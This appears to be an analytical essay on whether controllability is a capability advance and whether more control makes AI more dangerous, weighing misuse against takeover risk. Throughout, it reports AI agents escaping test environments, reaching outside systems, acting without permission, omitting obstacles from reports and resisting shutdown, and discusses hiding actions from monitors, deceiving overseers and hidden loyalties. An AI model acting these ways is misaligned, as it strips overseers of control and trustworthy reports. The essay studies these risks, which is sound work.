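In 2026 several AI agents got past the limits their developers had set, and the developers slowed down as a result. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organizations during tests, and the company paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

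OpenAI paused a second time in September. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on September 20, a research model that was supposed to train offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

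During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had also found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

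On September 28, between the ends of the two pauses, it emerged that OpenAI would also not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a model that was better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside services when that could be unsafe, and it was less reliable in reporting what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that "there's a trade-off".

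Users want an agent to finish the job and to use only means they have authorized, and there is a trade-off between the two. Suppose someone asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent finds that it needs a password it doesn't have. It can give up and leave the job undone, or it can search the user's other files for the password, which may let it finish the repair but by means the user never authorized. Training a model to persist makes it less likely to give up, but can make it more likely to take unauthorized steps. OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved at avoiding what it calls "model laziness", so the model did more of what users asked but gave them less control over how it did it.

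These events are good evidence that poor control can hold back both releases and training. They are weaker evidence about customers, who never had the chance to reject GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI held the model back while it was under scrutiny for earlier incidents. Poor control also doesn't always keep a model off the market. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale despite cheating frequently in METR's tests.

These cases also can't establish how much time better control would have saved. The August and September pauses lasted about 25 days in total, but they covered different kinds of work, and researchers could do other things in the meantime. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. That gap doesn't measure the delay either, because GPT-6.2 Astra is a different model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows when it would have appeared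 if its predecessor had passed the tests.

According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the successor was similar to GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, in most alignment tests, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI therefore did not require every aspect of control to improve before release. It still treated control as a selling point, telling customers that the new model's documents and spreadsheets followed their instructions more closely, Bloomberg reports.

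OpenAI increased its control over GPT-6.2 by making it refuse more cybersecurity requests, because the new model is better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted this restricts some legitimate research and leaves the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. A control method can therefore make a product less useful to customers while making the developer more willing to release it.

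Control can also speed up development without increasing sales. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for the ability to help improve AI systems. Before letting more of its own staff use the model in Codex, OpenAI tested its behaviour, strengthened the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' activity and can stop them. These safeguards could bring stronger systems sooner if they let OpenAI use the model for research it would otherwise have considered too risky.

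## Whether more control makes AI more dangerous

A system that does whatever its controller wants serves a malicious controller as well as a kind one. Suppose a town lets an AI system run its water supply according to the mayor's wishes. The system will provide clean water to every home if the mayor wants that, but it will also shut off water to the districts that voted for someone else if the mayor wants to punish them. The more reliably it follows the mayor's wishes, the more homes in those districts lose their water.

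The fifth of the six steps is that capability advances make systems more dangerous. If "capability" means what users can get done, the step depends on this argument from misuse.

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) examine the argument as it applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that would do virtually every kind of intellectual work much better than people. They think both failed and successful alignment could end in catastrophe. An AGI with its own goals might take power from humanity, and an AGI that served its operators might let them take it.

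The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that the danger of successful alignment follows from the definition of alignment. A completely aligned AGI tries to do what its operators want, "whatever that is". If such a system could dominate humanity, its operators could use it to do so, and they would have far more power than any existing technology gives anyone. If many people could use it, any of them might try to subjugate the rest.

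### Whose goals the system serves

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung deny that the definition alone can establish this. They restate the argument using the idea of an alignment target, the person or group whose goals the developers want the system to serve. If an AGI serves only group A, members of A can use it at the expense of everyone else, because nothing in the system's goals protects outsiders. But A could include everyone with a moral claim, leaving no outsiders. A water system that served all the town's residents would not cut off a district, even if the mayor wanted it to.

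This answers Friederich's argument about alignment, but it doesn't support the claim that controllability is safe. The broader target protects the districts by taking control away from the mayor without giving it to any other resident. Misuse requires a particular person who can get the system to do what they intend, and nobody can do that with a system that serves everyone's goals at once. Such a system also needs a rule for deciding between residents who disagree, for instance about watering lawns in a drought, and whoever writes the rule has some control over the outcome.

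Alignment also comes in degrees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that a partly aligned AGI might be safe enough not to take over, yet not obedient enough for anyone to carry out a catastrophic plan with it. This could work because long plans, such as taking over a country, depend heavily on reliable control. If a system follows each instruction 90% of the time, a plan that needs ten instructions in a row succeeds about 35% of the time. At 99%, the plan succeeds about 90% of the time.

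But partial alignment could also combine the dangers of misuse and takeover. Someone who wants a weapon design may need the system to obey only once, and an unreliable system will do that sooner or later. The same unreliability might leave the risk of takeover almost as high as before.

A system is statically aligned if its goals match its target's current goals, and dynamically aligned if they continue to match as the target's goals change. Suppose the mayor begins the year wanting to supply every home with water but becomes vindictive in June. A statically aligned system keeps supplying everyone, while a dynamically aligned one starts closing valves. The static system is safer in this case, but it would also keep pumping at the old rate during a drought, when the town needs to save water. With an AGI, such a mismatch between the system's goals and people's current goals could bring back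 the risk of takeover.

In this debate, controllability is closer to dynamic than to static alignment, since users who change their minds still expect the system to do as they ask. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open which kind current training produces. Training a model to follow arbitrary instructions suggests dynamic alignment, but training it to satisfy a fixed set of preferences suggests static alignment.

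### How control methods help people with bad aims

The conceptual argument fails, but misuse may still increase in practice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's basic reason is that without any alignment, nobody could rely on an AGI to carry out a plan, good or bad. They then look at particular methods.

Developers often use RLHF to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty benefit any user, including one who wants dangerous information. Harmlessness training works against this by teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model without enough training in helpfulness and honesty would be much less dangerous, even if it had never learned to refuse.

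OpenAI's early models offer some support for the view that more control makes AI more dangerous. InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at doing what people asked, including when they asked for toxic text. Toxic text is far less serious than a catastrophe, but the result shows that the same training made the model more useful to people with good intentions and to people with bad ones.

Some developers of these methods have acknowledged the problem. Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, is a variant of RLHF in which an AI model, guided by written principles, gives much of the feedback that people would otherwise give. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the original paper's admission that the method lowers the barrier to training models that behave as their creators intend, and so makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". One likely reason is that human raters can refuse to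 take part. A developer who used ordinary RLHF to train a model to write convincing extortion letters would have to find people willing to reward the best ones. With AI feedback, the developer could change the principles without telling anyone.

Representation engineering gives more direct control. Researchers find the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a property such as honesty, and strengthen them to make the model more honest. They can use the same technique to make it less honest. *The AI Alignment Paradox* claims more generally that the better developers align a model with their values, the easier it may be for an adversary to realign it with opposing ones.

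How much a method adds to misuse risk depends on who can apply it. Anyone who can send messages to a model can try to jailbreak it by writing prompts that get around its training. Fine-tuning is possible only if a company offers it as a service or publishes the model's parameters. Representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity. Publishing the parameters lets anyone use all three methods, and a little fine-tuning can then undo the model's refusals. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who found that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made an open model far more helpful to someone seeking pandemic agents.

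This weakens the defence that harmlessness training cancels out the danger of helpfulness training, because the effects of the two may not last equally well. If someone the developer wanted to stop can easily remove a model's refusals and leave its helpfulness intact, that person still benefits from the developer's work on helpfulness.

### Who could misuse the system

Ordinary users have the least access, but there are many of them and some will have bad aims. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung wrote in 2025 that no AI company had prevented misuse of its models, despite extensive efforts.

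The evidence on whether language models help people make biological weapons is mixed. In two 2024 studies, groups with a language model and the internet did not produce significantly more viable attack plans than groups with only the internet. Company tests in 2025 gave more reason to think that models help. Most people lack the laboratory skills and equipment to make such a weapon. An AGI would remove much of this protection, because it would by definition know at least as much as a team of experts, and it might direct robots to do the laboratory work.

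A system's designers can train it to have different safeguards or none, so they don't need to get around the existing ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider this the most straightforward route to catastrophic misuse. Good designers offer some protection, but a government or an employer could coerce them. Someone who stole the parameters would be in nearly the same position as the designers. Such theft is a realistic threat, since even the NSA and the CIA have suffered serious security breaches. Designers could also leave a well-aligned AGI unchanged and use the same methods to give a second system malicious goals.

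An AGI that serves group A would endanger only people outside A if its target stayed fixed. But anyone who can retrain the system can replace that target, so even the people it was built to serve may become its victims.

An AGI with the stable goal of resisting misuse might prevent some of it by itself, since its superior abilities should help it succeed. But customers usually want an assistant that does what they ask. Corrigibility creates a similar difficulty, because anyone who gains authority over a corrigible system, honestly or not, can repurpose it. A system that refuses new goals is safer if someone steals it, but more dangerous if its developers gave it the wrong goals.

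### Concentrated power

Rulers have always depended on other people. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to carry out orders and engineers to keep the electricity running. Any of them can refuse, warn the opposition or work slowly on purpose. This makes them hard for the president to control, which is one of the main protections against a coup.

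Soldiers and officials can refuse a president's orders. AI systems that could do the same jobs and always obeyed the president would remove that protection. Their obedience would make them dangerous even if they were no more competent than the people they replaced. This is a clearer case of harm from controllability than biological weapons, where the danger comes mainly from AI supplying knowledge and skill that the user lacks.

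Whether more control makes AI more dangerous depends greatly on whose control improves. If military robots obeyed only lawful orders, they would refuse to help a president stay in office illegally, as principled soldiers would. Such hard limits reduce what the president can do with the robots and give other people more control over how the president uses them. It would be worse if the systems secretly obeyed someone else. A contractor might train them to follow the chain of command in every test but take orders from the company's owner in a crisis. The government would then believe it had more control than it did.

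People who tried to use AI to seize power would also be taking a risk. They would have to give the systems weapons and important posts, and dismiss people who might have noticed a problem. If the systems had hidden goals of their own, the attempted coup would leave them well placed to take over. Misuse can therefore make an AI takeover more likely.

### Where the power goes without control

The main reply to the argument from misuse is that a powerful system remains powerful when people lose control of it. A system that runs a town's water supply still controls who gets water even if nobody can direct it. On this view, control moves existing danger from the system to the people who direct it, and the important question is which of them is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

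A simple model makes the reply exact. Let $P$ be the amount of power that AI systems exercise, and $c$ the share of it that people control. Let $m$ be the chance of catastrophe, per unit of power, when people direct it, and $t$ the chance when the systems direct it themselves. The danger is then

$$D = P\,[\,c\,m + (1-c)\,t\,].$$

Suppose $m$ is 0.05 and $t$ is 0.30, and better methods raise control from 0.5 to 0.9. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The table shows the danger per unit of power with these values, and then with $m$ and $t$ swapped.

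| | Control 0.5 | Control 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| **$m$ = 0.05, $t$ = 0.30** | | |
| Misuse | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| Takeover | 0.150 | 0.030 |
| Total | 0.175 | 0.075 |
| **$m$ = 0.30, $t$ = 0.05** | | |
| Misuse | 0.150 | 0.270 |
| Takeover | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Total | 0.175 | 0.275 |

With the first set of values, misuse risk rises by 80%, as the argument from misuse implies. But takeover risk falls by much more, so the total drops from 0.175 to 0.075. If the values are swapped, the same improvement in control makes the world more dangerous. In general, more control lowers the danger per unit of power if $t$ is greater than $m$, and raises it if $t$ is less than $m$.

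The total danger also depends on $P$, which control may increase. People give more work to a system that does as they ask, and better control may speed up development. With the first set of values, the power in use would have to grow to about 2.3 times its original level (0.175 divided by 0.075) to cancel the benefit of better control. That is a large increase for a single method to cause, but not for a whole field of research over a decade.

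### How dangerous an uncontrolled system would be

Much of the disagreement is about $t$. For a simple chatbot, $t$ is close to zero, because one that ignores its user mostly produces useless text. If $t$ were 0.01 and $m$ were 0.05, raising control from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the danger from 0.030 to 0.046. The argument that control is dangerous is therefore more convincing for weak systems than for strong ones. AI agents fall in between. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did harm that their developers had not intended, though nothing close to a catastrophe.

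The usual reason to expect a high $t$ for AGI is that power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system whose goals conflicted with people's would have a reason to take power from them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend this reasoning against two objections.

Sharadin, who also helped develop the conditional definition of capability, argues that seizing extreme amounts of power doesn't generally serve a goal better than seizing a moderate amount, and that it has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the drawbacks would be small for a system far superior to humans, and that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. Unlike "have fun tonight", a goal such as "maximize pleasure" has no natural limit, so more power always helps achieve it.

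The other objection is that an AGI may not pursue any single goal consistently. Its training might instead give it many competing habits that depend on the situation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that an AGI would almost certainly be able to plan, and that training could also produce habits of seeking power, since it rewards habits that work. They add that people don't consistently pursue a single goal either, yet many would probably take control of humanity if they could do so safely.

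They describe the case for a high $t$ as credible but not established. They also accept that systems that have limited goals, or that rely on habits instead of plans, might be less inclined to take over. So $t$ depends on how a system is built, and developers might be able to lower it without giving users more control. Someone who finds the objections convincing should think $t$ is low and worry more about misuse.

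### What the model leaves out

The model treats people as a single controller, but $m$ depends on which people are in control. Giving control of a powerful system to an elected government supervised by courts is different from giving it to a cult. A method that moves control from users to developers might greatly raise or lower $m$ without changing $c$. The controller might even be another AI system, and then control over the first system would do nothing to keep power with humans.

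The model also weights every catastrophe equally. A dictatorship that lasted for centuries would be terrible, but people might eventually escape it, unlike extinction. Someone who gives extinction more weight has a reason to accept more misuse risk in exchange for less takeover risk, if takeover is more likely than misuse to cause extinction. That isn't certain, since people could use AI to make weapons that kill everyone.

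How long each risk lasts also matters. Friederich points out that takeover risk should fall close to zero once developers know how to align an AGI and have done so, but misuse risk lasts as long as aligned AGI exists. A small risk repeated every year can add up to more than a large risk faced once. If the chance of catastrophic misuse were 1% a year, for example, the chance of at least one catastrophe would pass 30% after 36 years. A value of 0.05 for $m$ may therefore be reasonable for a decade but far too low for a century.

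### The power itself

Nielsen thinks the power AI confers matters more than who holds it because of what artificial superintelligence could do. He uses the term for AI that outperforms people in most areas and can act in the physical world. Such a system would speed up science, and deep knowledge of nature tends to be useful for both good and harmful purposes. Quantum mechanics helped to produce modern medicine and electronics, and also nuclear weapons.

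His main fear is what he calls a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows whether one exists. If one does, superintelligent AI might find it in a few years, while people without such AI would take centuries or never find it.

Nielsen illustrates the danger with a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligent AI to design a deadly virus and help release it. One such cult, Aum Shinrikyo in Japan, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders tried to bring about the end of the world. According to a historian whom Nielsen quotes, police found that the cult had enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed dozens, and they did not do more harm partly because its members lacked competence that AI could supply.

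An aligned system might refuse a harmful request, but Nielsen doesn't expect refusals to hold everywhere. Armies will want systems without such limits, and so will people who believe an AI should tell the truth about everything. Developers can reuse the methods behind a well-behaved product to build a system with fewer restrictions. He calls it a fallacy to confuse control over superintelligent AI with safety from it.

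In the model, Nielsen's view would be exactly right if $m$ and $t$ were equal, because the danger would then depend only on how much power there was. But he accepts that alignment work reduces some risks, including loss of control in the short term. His conclusion therefore also requires that this work increase the power in use by more than enough to cancel the reduction. With the invented values above, that means by a factor of more than 2.3. He gives no estimate of his own.

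The spread of AI could also raise $m$. Suppose 1,000 groups each had a system that could cause a global catastrophe, and each independently had a 0.1% chance of using it to do so. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands limits the number of people who could cause a disaster, but makes it easier for one of them to dominate everyone else, for example through a coup.

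Nielsen's example depends on control more than he acknowledges, because the cultist needs an AI that does what he asks. A superintelligent system that ignored its users would be no more help to him than to anyone else, though it might be dangerous for other reasons. Nielsen could reply that once AI has made dangerous knowledge easy to get, people can use that knowledge without AI. That is plausible for a simple recipe, but someone would first need enough control over an AI to get the recipe from it, unless the AI published it unprompted.

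Nielsen also considers a more hopeful reply. People in 5000 BCE would probably have predicted ruin for a world in which each person had 1,000 times as much destructive power. Instead, societies developed laws, courts and democracy. Nielsen agrees that better institutions helped a great deal, but he thinks it would be foolish to assume they will improve fast enough this time.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more optimistic about institutional measures. They argue that slowing the race between companies, requiring outside experts to assess systems before release, and making companies liable for harm could each reduce misuse or takeover risk without increasing the other. Such measures would help whether $m$ or $t$ is larger.

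They also think that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover. Misuse depends on people's motives, who has access and who is watching them, all of which governments can change after a system is in use. Once a sufficiently powerful system sets out to disempower humanity, institutions can do little to stop it. This is a reason to accept some more misuse risk for better control, but only while institutions can still restrain the people who have that control. A dictator whose AI systems had already replaced the army and the courts would be almost as hard to stop as the systems themselves.

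## Kinds of control that add little to what a user can do

In its strongest form, the argument covers any method that makes an AI system reliably do what people intend. Most of the methods discussed so far make systems better at carrying out requests, but developers also want systems that stop when told to, almost never fail badly, report honestly on their own work and keep within fixed limits. The strongest form holds only if each of these kinds of control also lets users do things they couldn't do before.

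### Accepting shutdown and correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for a corrigible agent. The agent must tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off. It must not manipulate or deceive them. It must repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least tell the programmers when one breaks. It must also preserve their ability to correct it, even when it builds other agents.

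This is hard because an agent with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on. One remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this reward can be too large as well as too small. For example, an agent scores 10 for finishing its task, but it has a fault, and there is a 50% chance that the programmers will notice and press the button. The agent can give up one point of its task score to hide the fault, which cuts the chance to 10%, or to behave alarmingly, which raises it to 90%. The table shows its average score for each choice.

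| Reward for shutting down | Do neither | Hide the fault | Behave alarmingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the agent gets no reward when the button is pressed, it does best by deceiving its programmers, and if it gets a reward of 20, it does best by frightening them into pressing it. It leaves the button alone when the reward equals what it would have earned from the task. Even then, it has no reason to put any resources into repairing a broken button, because it scores 10 whether or not the button works.

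Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) still calls the problem unsolved. Partial results show that repeated interruptions don't distort what an agent learns, but only for some learning algorithms and only in the long run. Christiano has argued that training an agent to defer to people could make corrigibility stable, but no result has yet shown whether he is right.

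One of the requirements is that the agent should keep pursuing its original task as long as nobody presses the shutdown button. A perfect solution would therefore leave the user's ordinary results unchanged. The programmers would gain the ability to stop the agent, which might prevent a disaster but would not get any of the user's work done.

With current systems, even that gain is small. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it, so an operator who controls that program can usually end it whatever the model replies. Soares and colleagues worried about later systems that could prevent the operator from doing so.

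Researchers have nevertheless tested whether current models comply. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity?*, used a setting devised by the research group Palisade. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve maths problems, which it fetched one at a time with a command. The third time it used the command, a message warned that the next use would shut down its machine, which would prevent it from submitting its answers. The model went ahead immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. In the others, it tried things like submitting early or reading the shutdown script.

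When the researchers told the model in advance to allow a shutdown, it complied 84% of the time. When they added that shutdown took priority over everything else and explained how to comply, it complied every time, even after they told it that a newer model would replace it. They concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive did.

In the discussion that followed, a critic argued that the model had still worked out that being shut down would obstruct its goal. The critic thought the clearer instructions had only outweighed this reasoning, which would grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks. The reply was that if people can set a system's priorities in plain words, the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, because the model's only known goal was the one in its instructions. It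 doesn't show how a model would behave if training had given it a lasting goal of its own.

On either interpretation, task performance fell as control increased. A model that obeyed the shutdown instruction in every run never finished the maths, because it shut down without submitting its answers. A benchmark that marked only the maths would have recorded a sharp drop in capability.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the ambiguity by letting agents check whether an order to stop came from an authorized operator. The researchers cut off recordings of agents doing programming work partway through, inserted an order to stop and recorded the model's response. They tested every combination of seven models, 150 tasks, six wordings of the order and ten positions for it, which made 63,000 tests. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another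 and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed to comply in at most 0.3% of the tests in any set, even though it often cheated in METR's tests. So a model can be easy to stop but hard to keep to the intended task.

Some models still put the task first. When warned that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On the set with the highest failure rate, removing the means of checking orders raised the failure rate to 47.5% for Qwen and from zero to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. Without that check, however, readiness to stop also helped impostors. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 forged orders, while Qwen obeyed none. Readiness to stop gives the operator more control only if the model can tell who is giving the order.

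These tests would not catch an agent that persuaded its operator never to order a shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also notes that the Palisade experiments included no task in which continuing would do significant harm, so they provide little evidence about what a model would do when a shutdown mattered most.

Thorstad adds that some remedies make agents less useful. One method trains an agent to have no preference between a longer and a shorter working life, so that it has no reason to resist shutdown. This gives the operator more control, but the user gets less of what they wanted. For example, if a short game offers one coin and a longer one offers two, an ordinary agent chooses the longer game and collects two. An agent trained this way chooses at random and collects 1.5 on average. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the trained agent would collect about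 half as many as the ordinary one.

The argument does apply to one part of corrigibility, accepting correction in the middle of a task, because this directly increases what a user can do. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests web agents whose users revise a request partway through, and scores the agents on whether they complete the new version. If an agent can do this, someone who orders a blue coat and then asks for a green one gets the green coat without starting again.

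### Removing very rare failures

A system that fails badly once in 10,000 uses succeeds 99.99% of the time. If its developer cuts the failure rate to one in 1,000,000, the success rate rises to 99.9999%, a gain of less than a hundredth of a percentage point. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the earlier version would have about a 90% chance of a perfect score and the later one about 99.9%, so most comparisons would show no difference. But over ten million uses, the expected number of failures falls from 1,000 to 10.

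If each failure wipes out a customer's records, the improvement saves 990 sets of records. But it lets hardly anyone do anything new, because nearly every user was already getting what they wanted nearly every time.

The exception is work with many steps. If a job needs 10,000 steps and one failure ruins it, the earlier version finishes about 37% of jobs and the later one about 99%. Removing rare failures then makes an impractical job practical. How much the same improvement adds to what a user can do therefore depends on the number of steps in their work, and can range from almost nothing to a great deal.

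Average scores hide some differences between real models. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) examined models that all had error rates well below 1% on variations of grade-school maths problems. On one template, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct 0.0614%. Over ten million such questions, the first would fail about 2,540 times and the second about 6,140. These are probably failures of competence rather than control, but a benchmark is just as likely to miss a rare failure of either kind.

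A tester measuring such a rate directly would need about three million uses without a failure to be 95% confident that it was below one in a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that samples from versions of a model made less safe, in which harmful outputs are more common, and corrects for the difference. Its estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

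Other researchers score how close each test input comes to causing a failure and extrapolate from the highest scores to forecast failures in real use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes models to make these forecasts more accurate, but a forecast can still be wrong if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked. A developer could use sampling or forecasting to show a large improvement in safety that left the model's benchmark score unchanged.

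### Honest reports

Someone asks an agent to correct 200 customer records, and it corrects 188 but can't open the other 12. It can report that the job is finished or list the 12 it missed. The agent's skill is the same either way, since it has already identified the records it couldn't open.

With the honest list, the user can correct 12 records by hand without checking all 200 to find them. An honest report of a task's result therefore directly increases what the user can do, even though the agent has done no more of the work.

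A report about the means the agent used, however, adds little to what the user can do. Suppose the agent opened the last 12 records with a password it found in a colleague's files, so that all 200 are now correct. If it admits this, the user can change the password and tighten the agent's permissions, and will probably have to raise the matter with the colleague, but the admission doesn't correct any more records. Soares and colleagues' condition that an agent must report a broken shutdown button is similar, because the button plays no part in the task.

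Tests can even penalize honesty. METR usually counts cheating as failure when it detects it, so a model that admits to cheating can score lower than one that hides it. Honesty can also matter to the operator without affecting the score. When Biyani and colleagues gave the models no way to check an order to stop, the agent kept working without refusing the order in 385 of the 502 responses that disobeyed it. An agent that announced it was carrying on would still have failed the test, but its operator would have known about the problem.

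Products can also improve in other ways while their reports become less complete, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Hard limits on behaviour

Hard limits reduce what users can do. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) uses "capability control" for methods that prevent anyone from getting certain behaviour out of a system. It argues that developers should pursue this separately from alignment because an aligned system's behaviour depends on context. A request may be acceptable in a classroom but not elsewhere, and people exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. A hard limit applies in every context. Under such a limit, a system would never give detailed guidance on making a pathogen deadlier, whoever asked and whatever reason they gave.

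Developers can limit a model through its training data, through changes to the model itself, or through filters and permissions around the finished product. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend combining all three because each has weaknesses. They also distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it. Refusal training mostly suppresses, so users can do less with the model, but the model keeps its competence and further training can bring the behaviour back. Leaving material out of the training data is more likely to remove the competence as well, though a model might infer some of what is missing from harmless facts. Both suppression and removal give the developer more control without letting users do anything new.

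One objection is that a fully aligned model would not need hard limits, because it would already handle dangerous requests well. Siddiqui and colleagues answer that if safety depends on the model's judgement of context, people can get around it by lying about the context. Another objection is that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for developers to remove the dangerous parts without damaging the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that removal is difficult, but argue that making a capability harder to reach still stops most people who would misuse it. They also accept that limits can harm legitimate work, since vaccine researchers need much of the same virology as someone making a weapon.

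Siddiqui and colleagues conjecture that most of the "alignment tax", the loss of performance that people blame on alignment, comes from capability control. Developers usually train for both at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. As evidence, Siddiqui and colleagues cite over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, and attribute it to safety limits rather than to any weakness in following what users want.

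Over-refusal shows that limits can make a model less useful, but not that they account for most of the alignment tax. InstructGPT is evidence against the conjecture that they do. It wrote much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to, so its training can't have imposed a strict limit on that behaviour, yet its scores still fell on reading comprehension and translation. A better test would train copies of the same model to follow instructions, add hard limits to only some of them, and compare their scores on tasks unrelated to the limits.

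If the conjecture is right, the distinction between user control and developer control matters even more. Most of the performance losses would come from methods that enforce the developer's limits, and few from methods that serve users' intentions. Saying that "control methods" raise capability, without separating the two kinds, would hide the fact that they affect it in opposite directions.

### The answer from trust

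A defender of the argument can reply that all four kinds of control add to user capability in the end, because they make people willing to trust AI with more. Suppose a hospital won't let an AI agent order drugs. The developer makes the agent stop when told to, cuts its rate of dangerous errors to one in a million, gets it to report every problem and prevents it from exceeding a maximum dose. The hospital then lets the agent order drugs, so its pharmacists can see more patients than before, even if the agent is no better at ordering on an ordinary day.

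OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor control, so better control can determine whether people get to use a system at all.

But the hospital could also have come to trust the agent because an independent auditor checked the agent's orders, an insurer agreed to pay for any harm, or a court held the developer liable for it. If everything that increases trust is a capability, then audits, insurance and courts are capabilities too, although none of them changes the agent. The claim would then no longer distinguish a new training method from a new contract clause, and a forged safety certificate would also count as a capability until someone discovered the forgery.

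The defender might count only changes to the AI system itself. That rules out courts and insurers, but not changes that make people trust the system more without making it more trustworthy. If the developer made the agent's messages sound more confident, the hospital might let it handle the ordering even though it was just as likely as before to make a dangerous mistake. The more confident tone would then count as a capability advance under this definition.

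The other option is to count only what a method directly lets users do. It is then false that any method that improves control also advances capability. An agent that accepts shutdown does no more of its user's work, an admission about a stolen password doesn't correct any records, and a hard limit takes options away. The claim may still be true of most methods in use, since RLHF, fine-tuning on good answers and Fang and colleagues' decoding method all help users get more of what they ask for. But people would have to check what a method does before concluding that it advances capability, even if they knew it improved control.

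The reply from trust works better for the version of the argument that rests on consequences. People give more work to systems they trust, and this can give more power to AI or to those who direct it. But insurance can have the same effect, so someone who opposes corrigibility research for this reason should also oppose insuring AI systems, unless they can show that the research increases the use of AI more than insurance does or does less to make that use safe.

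## What alignment progress would look like if the claim holds

Suppose the usual control methods, such as RLHF and fine-tuning on good answers, are capability advances. To conclude that these methods are not alignment progress, critics must also assume that no result can be both.

The same work can improve both safety and capability. Better brakes make a train safer, and they also let the railway run trains faster and closer together. In AI, *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) points out that RLHF can teach models both to write better summaries and to decline harmful requests. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate between AI systems as a safety method, and also describes how it can make a model more accurate at classifying images.

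A critic could keep the premise as a rule about credit, so that only work that adds nothing to capabilities counts as safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) comes close to this. It asks researchers to report their work's effects on both safety and general capabilities, to show that total risk has fallen. As a more cautious option, it suggests that safety research avoid adding to general capabilities at all. That precaution is coherent, but it would exclude useful safety work. For example, training that makes an agent honest would earn no credit, because an agent that honestly lists the 12 customer records it couldn't open also helps its user finish the job.

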